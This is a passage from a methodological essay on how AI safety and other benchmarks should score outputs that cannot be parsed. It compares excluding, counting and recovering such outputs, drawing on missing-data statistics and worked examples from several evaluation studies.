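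The common subset still leaves out 40.5% of the prompts, and its result need not hold for them. If only 2% of V's 400 missing outputs were unsafe, V's unsafe rate over all outputs would be 5.6%, making it clearly safer than T even though it did slightly worse on the common subset. Manski similarly criticizes economists who cannot estimate a policy's effect on the population of interest and instead estimate it precisely for a subgroup, arguing that they sacrifice relevance for certainty. A user of V will presumably send it hard prompts too, so a result that leaves most of them out covers only part of V's use. The subset also depends on which models the evaluator compares. Adding a third model with its own parse failures would remove more prompts and could change the result for T and V.

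Comparing V and T on a shared set of prompts also doesn't guarantee that V's parsed outputs are typical of its behaviour on those prompts. Suppose V sometimes refuses a dangerous request in one line and sometimes answers it at such length that it reaches the token limit and the output can't be parsed. If the evaluator asks once, the prompt enters the common subset only when V refuses. V would then look safer on that prompt than it would over many attempts.

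### Three kinds of missing data

Whether an evaluator can correct the score depends on why the labels are missing. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) explains when an analyst can ignore the process that causes missing data. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* describes the three categories that developed from Rubin's theory.

Data are missing completely at random when every case has the same chance of being missing. A server fault that deleted 40% of V's outputs regardless of their content would fit this description. The missing outputs would be as safe as the parsed ones, apart from chance variation, and excluding them would cause no bias. V's outputs in the example were not missing completely at random, because T's unsafe rate was twice as high on the prompts where only V failed as on the common subset, a gap too large to be explained by chance with groups of this size.

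Despite its name, the next category, missing at random, includes data that are missing for systematic reasons, as long as information the analyst has can account for those reasons. Suppose the evaluator had sorted the prompts beforehand into 500 mild and 500 severe ones. V's outputs parsed on 450 of the mild prompts, and 18 of those outputs (4%) were unsafe. They parsed on 150 of the severe prompts, and 30 of those outputs (20%) were unsafe. If the unparseable outputs in each group were unsafe at the same rate as the parsed ones, the labels would be missing at random given severity.

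Excluding unparseable outputs would still give the wrong answer here. V's unsafe rate comes out at 8.0% because severe prompts supply only a quarter of the parsed outputs but make up half of the test. Weighting the two groups equally gives 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.0%. 18% of V's missing outputs would be unsafe, which is above the upper flip point, so T would be the safer model.

Data are missing not at random when missing and observed cases still differ after the analyst accounts for all the recorded information. V's labels would be missing not at random if V tended to refuse briefly and comply at length, because the token limit would then remove mainly unsafe answers even among prompts of equal severity. Weighting by severity would then leave some of the error. Bell and colleagues found that even their best method, which worked well for data missing at random, underestimated the treatment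 effect by about 40% in simulations where the two groups lost opposite kinds of participants for reasons the data didn't record.

Evaluators who describe their parse failures as "missing at random" should explain what they mean. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that researchers had used the term inconsistently and sometimes unclearly. An evaluator could mean that failures were unrelated to the prompts or the answers, which would justify excluding them, or that failures depended only on recorded features of the prompts, which would justify weighting the remaining outputs.

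We can't tell from the labels alone whether the weighting is right. Hazewinkel, Tilling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trial arm outcome variance difference after dropout* that no statistical test can distinguish data that are missing at random from data that are missing not at random. Such a test would need the missing values. Manski considers the missing-at-random assumption rarely credible when participants leave an experiment before researchers observe their outcomes. He proposes starting with the worst-case bounds and adding assumptions one at a time, because stronger assumptions give more precise answers that are harder to believe. For V, making no assumption gives a range of 4.8% to 44.8%, assuming that severity explains the missing labels gives 12.0%, and assuming that the labels are missing completely at random gives the reported 8.0%. Unlike trial researchers, who cannot measure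 patients they have lost, evaluators can still read an unlabeled output unless it is blank or the request failed.

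## The case for excluding unparseable outputs

An evaluator who excludes parse failures reports only on outputs that could be labeled safe or unsafe. Clinical researchers call the equivalent analysis per-protocol, because it covers only the patients who followed the trial's procedure. Defenders of exclusion argue that a missing label is not evidence of unsafe behavior, and that any rule for filling it in adds errors. They can argue this without claiming that the missing outputs are safe.

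### Why a missing label is not a safety finding

In the earlier example from the bias benchmark BBQ, a model that writes "the passage doesn't show who lost the file" has given the unbiased answer, even if the parser was looking for the letter B. If the evaluator counts that reply as biased, the score includes bias that the model didn't show. On this view, following a format is a separate skill. An evaluator who cares about it can report the parse rate next to the safety score. If the two are combined into a single number, readers can't tell whether a poor result comes from biased answers or formatting errors.

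The argument for exclusion looks even stronger when the unparseable output comes from the judge. If the judge writes its verdict as malformed code, the tested model has already given a complete answer, and it seems wrong to penalize the model for the judge's mistake.

Assigning labels to unparseable outputs also distorts the scores of the safest models the most. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 5% of them unsafe, and the evaluator can't parse 40, which are unsafe at the same rate as the rest. Excluding them gives the correct rate of 5%. Counting them as safe gives 4.8%, while counting them as unsafe gives 8.8%, because 38 of the 88 outputs counted as unsafe are actually safe.

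The defence of exclusion depends on failures being unrelated to safety, and this example assumes that they are. It also helps if failures are rare, because excluding 1% of a model's outputs can't move its score by more than one point. Shifts that small can't reverse a ten-point difference between two models, but they could reverse a half-point difference. Similar failure rates across models help only if the resulting errors are similar enough to cancel. An evaluator can count each model's failures directly, but needs other evidence to show that they are unrelated to safety.

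### Judge errors under twelve prompts

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* measured how much a safety score depends on the wording of the judge's instructions, and tested whether exclusion had affected its results. Six models each gave one response to each of 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4-6, labelled every response under 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. The prompts varied in whether they asked for a claim-by-claim or an overall assessment and in whether they gave the judge an expert persona, with three wordings for each of the four combinations.

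For each tested model m, the study defines the "swing" as the highest harmful rate under any judge prompt j minus the lowest:

swing(m) = maxⱼ r(m, j) − minⱼ r(m, j)

DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a swing of 24.2 points, even though its responses didn't change. A swing therefore measures how much a model's score varies rather than how unsafe the model is.

All the parse errors in this study came from the judge. Of 28,812 judgments, the main results exclude the 4.6% that had no readable verdict. The error rate for each prompt was between 3.6% and 5.4%, which, according to the study, suggests that errors were approximately random with respect to the prompt's design. As a check, the study calculated the swings, in percentage points, under three treatments of the errors.

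| Tested model | Errors counted as harmful | Errors excluded | Errors counted as not harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 25.2 | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 14.8 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| GLM-5 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Mean | 13.7 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

Counting the errors as not harmful changes no model's swing by more than 0.3 points. Counting them as harmful raises the mean from 11.5 to 13.7 and leaves the models in the same order. The study concludes that its main findings hold. That is reasonable for the claim that judge wording matters, because the largest swings barely change.

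The results for individual models are less reassuring. GPT-4.1's swing rises from 2.1 to 5.5 points, and those of GLM-5 and MiniMax M2 rise by more than four points each. For any model and prompt, counting errors as harmful instead of not harmful raises the harmful rate by the share of judgments with errors. MiniMax M2's swing could therefore rise from 4.0 to 8.8 points only if its error rate differed by at least about 4.8 points between two of the prompts. When all six models are pooled, the error rate differed by at most 1.8 points between prompts. Some of the extra variation could be chance, because each model had only about 400 judgments per prompt, but the pooled range clearly understates how much one model's score can depend on the rule.

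The study attributes the larger increases to models with higher parse-error rates but does not list those rates. If the rates differed between models, that weakens the argument that a judge's failure is no evidence about the tested model. The same judge read every response under the same prompts, so the difference must come from the responses themselves. Some may have been harder to judge because they were longer or because they mixed a refusal with partial help.

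The unchanged order also ranks the models by the size of their swings, not by safety. Across the 12 prompts, GPT-4.1's harmful rate averaged about 4.5% and MiniMax M2's about 1.6%. If the evaluator counted errors as harmful, MiniMax M2 would look less safe than GPT-4.1 once its error rate was more than about three percentage points higher. Readers would need each tested model's error rate to rule this out.

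Another problem with GLM-5 is that its swing with errors excluded is 6.4 points in this check but 18.6 in the study's main results, which also exclude errors. For the other five models, the two figures differ by no more than 0.8 points. The mean swing is 13.4 points in the main results and 11.5 in the check, a discrepancy almost as large as the effect of counting every error as harmful. Until someone explains it, the check is only modest support for exclusion.

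### Unequal failure rates that changed no conclusion

In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, an audit of a document-classification benchmark, failure rates varied far more between models, from 0.02% for gpt-oss-20b to 7.2% for Mistral 7B. The audit counts failures as errors by default and excludes them as a check. Excluding them did not reverse any comparison or change whether any difference was statistically significant.

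These comparisons were between prompts given to the same model. A model that often breaks the format may do so under both prompts, in which case much of the effect of excluding failures cancels. The effect may not cancel between different models. Excluding failures raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by about three points, but gpt-oss-20b had so few failures that excluding them could change its score by at most about 0.02 points. Excluding failures would therefore change the gap between the two models by about three points, which matters only if their scores are close.

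Exclusion can even be the cautious choice when it works against the evaluator's own claim. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of getting a model's ratings of the emotions in a photograph of a face: parsing its written reply, or using the probability it assigns to "yes". The paper argues that parsing makes models look worse than they are. It excludes unreadable replies and notes that this favours parsing, so parsing's true disadvantage may be larger than reported.

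*Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) found something similar with images of bowel tissue. A prompt change lowered accuracy by about fourteen points, and by about three points more when unparseable responses were counted as errors. Excluding those responses had therefore made a real difference look smaller, not created a false one.

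This defence is easier to make for accuracy tests, where excluding failures never gives a lower score than counting them as wrong. In a safety test, exclusion can raise or lower the score, so parse rates alone don't show which model benefits.

### Dropping a whole condition below 80%

Exclusion becomes harder to defend as the share of unparseable outputs grows, and some evaluators set a minimum parse rate for this reason. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small open models on five benchmarks with five versions of each prompt. After each answer, they asked the model to state its confidence as a number. Each combination of model, benchmark and prompt was a "cell" of 500 questions. If they could parse a confidence figure from fewer than 80% of the replies in a cell, they left that cell out of their averages for stated confidence, because the parsed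 replies were "no longer representative" of it.

Under this rule, verbose model V from the worked example would have received no score because its parse rate was 60%, so its misleading two-point lead over terse model T would not have appeared. But the evaluation then no longer covers the conditions in which a model fails most.

The exact threshold made little difference to this study. On MMLU-Pro, the hardest of the five benchmarks, moving it to 70% or 90% changed each model's average overconfidence (stated confidence minus accuracy) by no more than two points. But the overconfidence was very large, at 60 to 78 points. In a cell with a parse rate of exactly 80% and 60 points of overconfidence on the parsed replies, overconfidence across all replies would still be 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100 = 28 points even if every unparsed reply had given a correct answer with zero confidence.

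Most safety comparisons have no such margin. At a parse rate of 80%, the worst-case bounds on a model's unsafe rate are 20 points apart, which is ten times V's reported lead over T. An 80% threshold can be enough to support a conclusion with a margin as large as Karmakar and Chatterjee's, but not a ranking of models that differ by a few points.

### When the model is at fault

The argument for exclusion takes a different form in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, a study of 53 models on basic arithmetic. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) first look for an answer in the box that the prompt requested, then after phrases such as "the answer is", then in code blocks and finally in the last lines of the reply. They checked 500 responses by hand and report that this procedure failed on 1.3% of them.

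Srivastava and colleagues attribute 47% of the failures to replies with several contradictory answers, 31% to answers buried in thousands of tokens, and 22% to breakdowns such as endless repetition of one character. A 1.3% failure rate in 500 responses means six or seven failures, too few to produce those percentages, so the breakdown presumably describes a larger set. They conclude that the failures are "genuine model issues rather than parser limitations" and give this as a reason to exclude them from accuracy.

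The reason given for excluding unparseable outputs works better as an argument for counting them as failures. When a model contradicts itself or repeats one character until it runs out of tokens, the person who asked the question has no usable answer, and exclusion removes that failure from the model's score. If the parser had instead missed a clear answer, the evaluator would be at fault, and exclusion would at least avoid penalising the model for it.

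A defender of exclusion can reply that a safety score is different, because a model that repeats one character has failed without harming anyone. This argument is fair for empty or meaningless outputs, but it doesn't cover an answer buried in thousands of tokens, where a user could still find dangerous instructions, or an output that refuses a request in one paragraph and carries it out in the next. An evaluator deciding whether to exclude an output therefore needs to know what it contains, as well as whether the model was responsible for the failure.

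Strict exclusion would make one of the study's main findings hard to see. When Srivastava and colleagues limited Qwen3-14B to 1,024 tokens, its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 35.2%. If they had dropped every unfinished output, and the model had answered the rest as well as before, accuracy would have stayed near 86.5%. Many unfinished outputs must therefore have been scored as wrong. The parser may have taken a number from their last lines, or the program may have counted them despite the stated rule. The published pseudocode adds every response to the total, whether or not the parser finds an answer.

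### What a low pooled failure rate can hide

A failure rate of 1.3% can still matter, because it is an average over all the models and one model's rate could be much higher. If K models each supply the same number of outputs and the pooled failure rate is f, a single model's failure rate can be as high as K × f, capped at 100%. With 53 models and a pooled rate of 1.3%, one model could fail on 69% of its outputs if the other 52 never failed. With the six models in the judge-configuration study and a pooled rate of 4.6%, one model's rate could be as high as 27.6%.

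Such extremes are unlikely, but the failures in the arithmetic study were probably uneven. Srivastava and colleagues also report how often each model followed the formatting instruction, with averages from 47.2% for Llama-3.2-1B to 99.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The parser accepts other formats, so these are not parse rates, but a model that ignores the requested format half the time depends much more on the parser's less reliable fallback rules. In the hand-checked sample, extraction from the requested box succeeded 94.2% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the last-line rule.

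Pooling can also hide a failure that occurs under only one prompt. With their baseline prompt, Karmakar and Chatterjee could parse Mistral 7B's stated confidence in only 0.2% of its replies on SST-2, a test of sentiment in film reviews. With three other prompts, the rate on the same test was between 94.0% and 98.8%. Averaged over all four prompts and all five benchmarks, Mistral 7B's parse rate was about 66%, which reflects neither its near-total failure under the baseline prompt nor its good performance under most of the others.

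## The case for counting every output

People who use a model receive all of its replies, including those that an evaluator's parser can't read. Some evaluators therefore keep every output in the denominator and decide in advance how to score the unparsed ones. They argue that scoring only the parsed replies overstates the performance of a model whose replies often fail to parse.

### A denominator the model cannot change

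Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 100 of 1,000 prompts. An update then adds so much commentary to 60 of those replies that the parser can no longer label them. If the evaluator excludes the 60, the reported unsafe rate falls from 10% to 4.3% (40 of 940), although the model is no safer. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a developer who tests several versions and keeps the one with the best score will tend to pick versions whose unsafe replies the parser can't label.

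If the evaluator counts the 60 replies as unsafe, the rate stays at 10% and the developer gains nothing. Counting them as safe lowers the rate to 4.0%, which makes the model look even safer than excluding them does. A fixed denominator therefore removes the incentive only when unparseable replies count as unsafe.

With a fixed denominator, the evaluator also scores every model on the same prompts, including the hard ones, no matter how many models are compared. But this does not settle which model is safer. In the earlier worked example, the verbose model V looks safer than the terse model T if parse failures count as safe, and less safe if they count as unsafe. An evaluator who counts every parse failure the same way reports one end of the worst-case bounds as the score.

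The argument about users is most convincing when the deployed software parses replies the way the evaluation does. If a website uses a model to label posts "allow" or "remove" and its program can't find the label, a harmful post may stay up unchecked. In a chat window, a person can usually read an answer that a parser missed, so the parse failure doesn't affect them.

### Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis

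Clinical researchers face a similar choice when patients in a trial stop taking their medicine. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps these patients in their assigned groups, while a per-protocol analysis excludes them.

In a hypothetical trial, 100 patients get a useless drug, 100 get a placebo, and 65 recover in each group. Thirty patients in the drug group feel too ill to finish the course, and only 9 of them recover. Of the 70 who finish, 56 recover. If everyone in the placebo group finished, a per-protocol analysis would compare 80% with 65%, and the drug would appear to work only because the sickest patients left that group. An intention-to-treat analysis correctly gives 65% for both groups.

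Researchers still use per-protocol analysis to estimate what a treatment does for people who actually take it. Gringras, who trained as a doctor, applied both intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis to safety evaluation. His intention-to-treat analysis counts parse failures as unsafe, and he interprets the result as the safety of the deployed system. His per-protocol analysis excludes them, and he interprets that result as the safety of the underlying model.

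The analogy is imperfect because the researchers in the drug trial know whether the 30 patients who stopped went on to recover. A parse failure is more like a patient nobody can trace, because the outcome is missing. Keeping such patients in the analysis requires an assumption about what happened to them. Trials of smoking treatments, for instance, commonly count people who can't be traced as still smoking, on the reasoning that those who relapse are more likely to stop replying. An evaluator who counts parse failures as unsafe needs a comparable reason to think they are.

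### Gemini 3 Pro under both rules

Gringras's study tested whether scaffolds (multi-step software such as agent frameworks) make models less safe. It compared direct questioning with three scaffolds. Under ReAct, the model reasons in a loop of up to five rounds. Under the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first can revise it. Under map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

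Gringras ran six models on 2,617 test cases under all four configurations, for a total of 62,808 observations. He publicly registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data. Pooled over models and benchmarks, 72.8% of direct answers were safe, compared with 72.1% under ReAct, 72.2% under the multi-agent scaffold and 65.5% under map-reduce.

Gemini 3 Pro seemed to be an exception to the small average effect of ReAct. Its safe rate on the multiple-choice tests fell from 83.6% without a scaffold to 76.5% with ReAct, a drop that Gringras gives as 7.0 points after rounding. But ReAct also raised its parse-failure rate from 3.7% to 11.9%, and this analysis counted each failure as unsafe. With failures excluded, the safe rate was 86.8% without a scaffold and 86.9% with ReAct.

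The rule also changes how Gemini compares with the other models. The table gives the safe rates of all six under ReAct.

| Model | Parse failures | Safe, failures counted as unsafe | Safe, failures excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1% | 84.6% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.3% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.3% | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.8% | 78.6% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.9% | 76.5% | 86.9% |
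| Mistral Large 2 | 1.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |

Gemini ranks fifth if unparseable outputs count as unsafe and first if the evaluator excludes them. The other five models keep the same order under either rule. Even without a scaffold, Opus leads Gemini by 2.1 points under one rule and trails it by 0.3 under the other.

Most of the study's results depend much less on the rule. The study compares three scaffolds with direct questioning for each of the six models, and in 15 of these 18 comparisons the two analyses differ by about one point or less. The exceptions are Gemini under ReAct, Gemini under map-reduce and Opus under map-reduce. Leaving out failures shrinks Opus's fall under map-reduce from 9.2 points to 5.3, so the failures explain only part of the fall.

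### Why the same study also gives a fall of 1.6 points

Gringras reports Gemini's fall under ReAct as 1.6 points in his main results by model and 5.6 points in a passage in the text. He does not reconcile these figures with the fall of 7.0, but they are consistent if each covers a different set of tests.

The 7.0-point fall is measured across 2,117 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 800 come from BBQ and 817 from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The other 500 must come from a factual recall test that Gringras included as a control, not from his sycophancy test, which measures whether a model resists agreeing with a user's stated opinion. Gemini gave the safe answer to only 6.0% of the sycophancy questions. If they were in this set, its safe rate could be at most 77.8%, even with perfect answers to everything else, but the reported rate is 83.6%.

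The remaining test combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which check whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing safe ones. If Gemini's score on this test's 500 prompts did not change, adding them to the 2,117 questions would reduce a 7.0-point fall to about 5.7 points, close to the 5.6 in the text.

The 1.6-point figure pools the four safety benchmarks, including sycophancy but not factual recall. Gemini's sycophancy score rose from 6.0% to 18.0% under ReAct. Because sycophancy makes up 500 of the 2,617 cases, this rise adds 2.3 points to the pooled score and offsets much of the fall on the other tests.

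That rise came mostly from an increase in the share of replies that could be parsed. Across the four configurations, the parser could not read 70.5% of Gemini's sycophancy replies, which Gringras counted as sycophantic. Among the replies it could read, the safe rate was 31.2% without a scaffold and 46.2% with ReAct. Dividing the overall scores by these rates implies parse rates of about 19% without a scaffold and 39% with ReAct. If the parse rate had stayed at 19%, the score would have risen only from 6.0% to about 8.9%.

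ReAct therefore made Gemini's replies easier to parse on the sycophancy test and harder to parse on the multiple-choice tests combined. The small 1.6-point figure combines a rise and a fall that are both due in large part to the parser, so it is no better a measure of ReAct's effect on Gemini's safety than the 7.0 figure.

The 6.0% safe rate also makes Gemini look like the most sycophantic of the six models, with a rate well below Llama 4's 11.0%. Among parsed replies, Gemini's rate is 31.2%, close to Mistral Large 2's overall rate of 32.2%. Neither Gemini figure is very reliable, because about 81% of the direct replies are missing and its true safe rate could be anywhere from 6% to 87%.

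### Where Gemini's failures came from

A token limit may have contributed. Gringras planned to allow 1,024 tokens for direct answers and 2,048 under the scaffolds, but what he calls a configuration error set the limit at 1,024 throughout. A model that reasons in several rounds could easily run out of tokens before answering.

The published results don't establish that a shortage of tokens caused Gemini's parsing failures. All six models had the same limit, yet none of the other five had a failure rate above 1.9% under ReAct. The error didn't affect direct answers, for which 1,024 tokens was the planned limit, but about 81% of Gemini's direct sycophancy replies still failed to parse. Its failure rate on that test was lower under ReAct, although a shortage of tokens should have raised it.

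Gringras, the study's only author, instead attributes Gemini's parse failures to the extraction code, which he developed with Claude Opus 4.6. He says he is not a machine learning researcher. Opus did most of the work on the test pipeline, scoring and statistical analysis, and helped prepare the manuscript. It was also one of the six models tested and had the highest overall safety score.

Under ReAct, a parser built with Opus's help failed on 11.9% of Gemini's replies and 1.1% of Opus's own. Counting these failures as unsafe moves Gemini from just ahead of Opus to eight points behind it. Someone who develops a parser while looking mainly at one model's replies will tend to write patterns that suit those replies, even without intending to favour that model.

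Gringras repeated the main analysis without Opus, on 52,340 observations, and reached the same conclusions about the scaffolds. That check addresses the influence of Opus's own scores but doesn't change how the parser treats Gemini. In a blog post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, he accepts that small decisions during development may have favoured replies like Opus's. He thinks the strongest test of his results would be a replication with a pipeline built on a different model.

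If the parser was at fault, the 7.0-point fall doesn't measure the safety of a deployed system, because nobody who uses Gemini runs its replies through this parser. The same blog post describes a joint exercise from late 2024 in which government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran one model on the same school mathematics problems. They got different results and traced the discrepancy to output parsing and token limits. If they had been running a safety test and had counted unparseable outputs as unsafe, they could have published three different unsafe rates for one model.

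Counting every output also requires deciding what counts as an output. About 90% of the rows Gringras collected for Gemini were errors, which he attributes to the provider's rate limits. He repeated the requests until each case had a reply, and he analyzed only the successful requests. In a smaller experiment with a modified map-reduce scaffold, he left Gemini out because only 54% of its multiple-choice replies parsed. His intention-to-treat analysis therefore covers every completed reply in the main experiment, but not everything a user might encounter.

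### What a failure should count as

The right score for a failed output depends on what the prompt asked for. The combined XSTest and OR-Bench test has 125 prompts that a model should refuse and 375 that it should answer. A blank reply gives no harmful help in the first group but leaves a legitimate request unanswered in the second. If the evaluator scores blanks prompt by prompt, a model that returned nothing would score 25%. The same model would score 0% if every blank counted as unsafe and 100% if every blank counted as safe.

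Blank replies are easy to score. But a reply to a harmful request that stops at the token limit may already contain most of the instructions, and a judge may return a malformed verdict on a completely harmful answer. A rule that treats every failure on a harmful prompt as a refusal would count both answers as safe.

In a bias test such as BBQ, a model that returns nothing on an ambiguous question has neither chosen the safe "unknown" option nor relied on a stereotype. The empty reply should count as an error if the score is accuracy, but not as a biased answer if the score is the share of replies that pick the stereotyped person.

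A readable reply without an option letter is more likely to be safe than a blank one. Gringras gave five models, not including Gemini, 60 BBQ questions both with and without the answer options. Their answers were safe 83.0% of the time with options and 99.2% without them, mainly because models answering freely often explained that the passage gave too little information. Some unparsed replies to the multiple-choice version may be similar explanations, and a rule that counts every parsing failure as unsafe would misjudge them.

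The sycophancy test counts a parse failure as agreement with the user, even if the reply was blank, cut short or a refusal to take sides, so the recorded value can be far from what the model wrote. For Gemini without a scaffold, the implied parse rate means that the parser couldn't read about 86% of the replies counted as sycophantic.

*ScopeBench*, the test of cultural norms, keeps unparsed replies in the denominator but never counts one as an error. This avoids recording errors that nobody has observed. But each additional parsing failure can only lower the error rate or leave it unchanged, and a model whose replies never parsed would have an error rate of zero. The rule is safest when parsing failures are rare and the parse rate appears next to the score.

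When a test asks a model to choose the better of two answers, an evaluator can count an unparseable output as a tie worth half a point. This rewards a model for producing unparseable outputs on questions it would probably get wrong. Suppose one model gives a parseable choice on 40 of 100 pairs and is right on 36 of them. It gets 36 points for those and 30 for the 60 ties, a total of 66. A model that always gives a parseable choice and is right 65 times scores lower, even though it gave nearly twice as many correct answers. If unparseable outputs counted as wrong, the scores would be 36 and 65.

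An evaluator doesn't have to treat parse failures the same way in every statistic. *LeanReviewBench* leaves them out of precision and recall but keeps them in the denominator of accuracy. Excluding them from precision is clearly reasonable, because precision is the share of a reviewer's objections that are justified, and an unreadable review makes no objection. The case is weaker for recall, the share of real faults that the reviewer finds. A reviewer that returns nothing useful about a faulty piece of work has missed the fault, so excluding that case overstates its recall.

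### When counting failures creates an effect

Counting parse failures can make two conditions look different when they differ only in how often replies parse. The risk is higher when the experiment itself can garble replies, as in a study of whether models can detect changes to their own internal workings. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight open models while they worked on ordinary test questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. The "sham" runs used the same questions with no alteration.

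The share of altered runs in which a model reports a change is its hit rate, H. The share of sham runs in which it reports one is its false-alarm rate, F. A high hit rate proves little on its own, because a model that always claims to notice something has a hit rate of 100%. Ferrara therefore uses a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which compares the two rates:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 50% has a d′ of about 1. A model that reports changes equally often in both kinds of run has a d′ of 0, whatever the rate.

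Over more than 78,000 measurements, none of the eight models distinguished altered runs from sham runs better than chance. Ferrara trained a version of one model for the task, and it classified 100 altered and 100 sham runs correctly, with a d′ of 5.15, so the test could detect the ability where it existed.

The models had to reply in a fixed data format, and an alteration could corrupt the reply. Ferrara records malformed replies as results, but never treats them as evidence that the model noticed something, and runs the comparison both with and without them. Two invented cases show why both comparisons are necessary. Each has 100 altered runs and 100 sham runs, and the model can't tell them apart in either case.

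In case A, the model reports a change in every readable reply, but only 60 replies are readable in the altered runs and 30 in the sham runs. In case B, the model would report a change half the time in both kinds of run. All its sham replies are readable, but the alteration garbles 40 of the 50 replies that would have reported no change.

| Case | H and F, failures excluded | d′ | H and F, failures counted as "no change" | d′ |
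|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% and 100% | 0 | 60% and 30% | 0.78 |
| B | 83% and 50% | 0.97 | 50% and 50% | 0 |

Counting the failures corrects a false result in case B but produces one in case A. The effect depends on what the model would have reported in the missing replies, which the evaluator can't learn from the number of failures. Reversing the failure rates in case A would give a d′ of −0.78, as though the model reported changes more often when there were none. Gemini's 7.0-point fall resembles case A, since ReAct changed how many replies the parser could read but barely changed the safe rate among those it could read.

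Filling in missing replies can also make a small experiment look like a large one. When Ferrara split one set of results by whether the alteration was still active during the question, he had 12 complete pairs of altered and sham runs in each half for one model and 10 in each half for another. He found a d′ of 0 in all four groups. With ten pairs, two replies could raise d′ from 0 to about 0.8, if the model reported a change in two altered runs and no sham runs. This calculation uses a common adjustment that replaces 0% with 5%, because Φ⁻¹ has no finite value at zero. Adding 90 pairs of failures coded as "no change" would bring the total to 100 pairs without adding any readable replies.

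The same coding can hide a real ability. Ferrara's other main measure is the probability that an altered run receives a higher detection score than a sham run, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means chance. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on 10 readable pairs, and neither reply parses in another 90 pairs. If the evaluator gives all the unparsed replies a detection score of zero, those 90 pairs become ties and the overall figure falls to 0.54. In one part of his study, where models had to mention a change without being asked about it, Ferrara obtained no complete pairs and gave no estimate. Coding every missing reply as "no change" would have given exactly 0.5, and a reader could have mistaken missing data for evidence that the models noticed nothing.

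## The case for recovering the answer

Evaluators who exclude parse failures and those who count them both accept that the labels are missing. Defenders of recovery argue that evaluators cause most of these missing labels themselves, by using too narrow a pattern, setting the token limit too low or asking unclearly for an answer. They think evaluators should obtain as many labels as possible before choosing a rule for the rest.

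Recovering missing labels reduces the uncertainty in a model's safety score. In the worked example, the verbose model V lost 400 of 1,000 outputs, so its worst-case bounds were 40 points apart. If the evaluator recovers 300 of those labels, the bounds are 10 points apart, whatever the labels turn out to be. Choosing whether to exclude the missing outputs or count them can't narrow the bounds, because neither rule adds information about those outputs.

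### Patterns that accept more formats

The easiest remedy is to loosen the extraction pattern and rerun it on the saved outputs. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested 68 language models on pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair containing a function with a security flaw and its repaired version. They prompted each model to write "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable" on the first line, and gave credit for a pair only if the model flagged the flawed function and cleared the repaired one.

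Ministral-3-8B put its verdicts in bold, and the pattern used to extract them missed 14.1% of functions. A pattern that allowed for bold type missed 0.5%, and the model's score rose from 8.3% to 11.4% of pairs. The same change shifted the scores of three other models by less than a percentage point each. Recovery is most convincing in cases like this, because the model's text stays the same and any reader can confirm the verdict.

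Other patterns differ far more. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) scored Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the patterns from three popular evaluation frameworks and keeping the other settings the same. The model's accuracy was 80.3%, 77.0% or 2.2%, depending on the framework. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that patterns can also change a ranking. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a strict pattern ranked Qwen3-8B first among three Qwen3 models and Qwen3-14B last. A version that accepted more phrasings swapped those two.

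Even permissive parsing rules leave some outputs unparsed. *QuickScope* (2026), which presents a method for finding the questions that models get wrong most often, reports unparsed rates of 5.2% and 9.3% for two models on a grid task after the fallback rules had run. Making the rules more permissive also risks the wrong labels described earlier. If a model wrote that it couldn't work out a ball's speed from 2 frames, the last-number rule in *QuantiPhy* (2025), a test of physical reasoning, could return 2 as the model's answer.

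### A second model that reads the reply

A language model can find answers in phrasings that nobody wrote a pattern for. Yu and colleagues trained 19 versions of such a model, xFinder, on 26,900 labelled replies. On kinds of question that were not in the training data, the smallest version extracted the answer correctly 93.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the best pattern-based framework and 69.6% for GPT-4, which had no special training for the task. The framework could handle only lettered options and mathematics, so its figure covers only those two kinds of question.

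Molfese and colleagues compared xFinder and their own 18 patterns with human readers. The table shows each method's agreement with the human readers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and reaches 100 when two readers always agree. The last column shows agreement between the human readers.

| What the prompt included | Patterns | Larger xFinder | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
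| Question only | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Instruction to reason first | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |
| Required answer format | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
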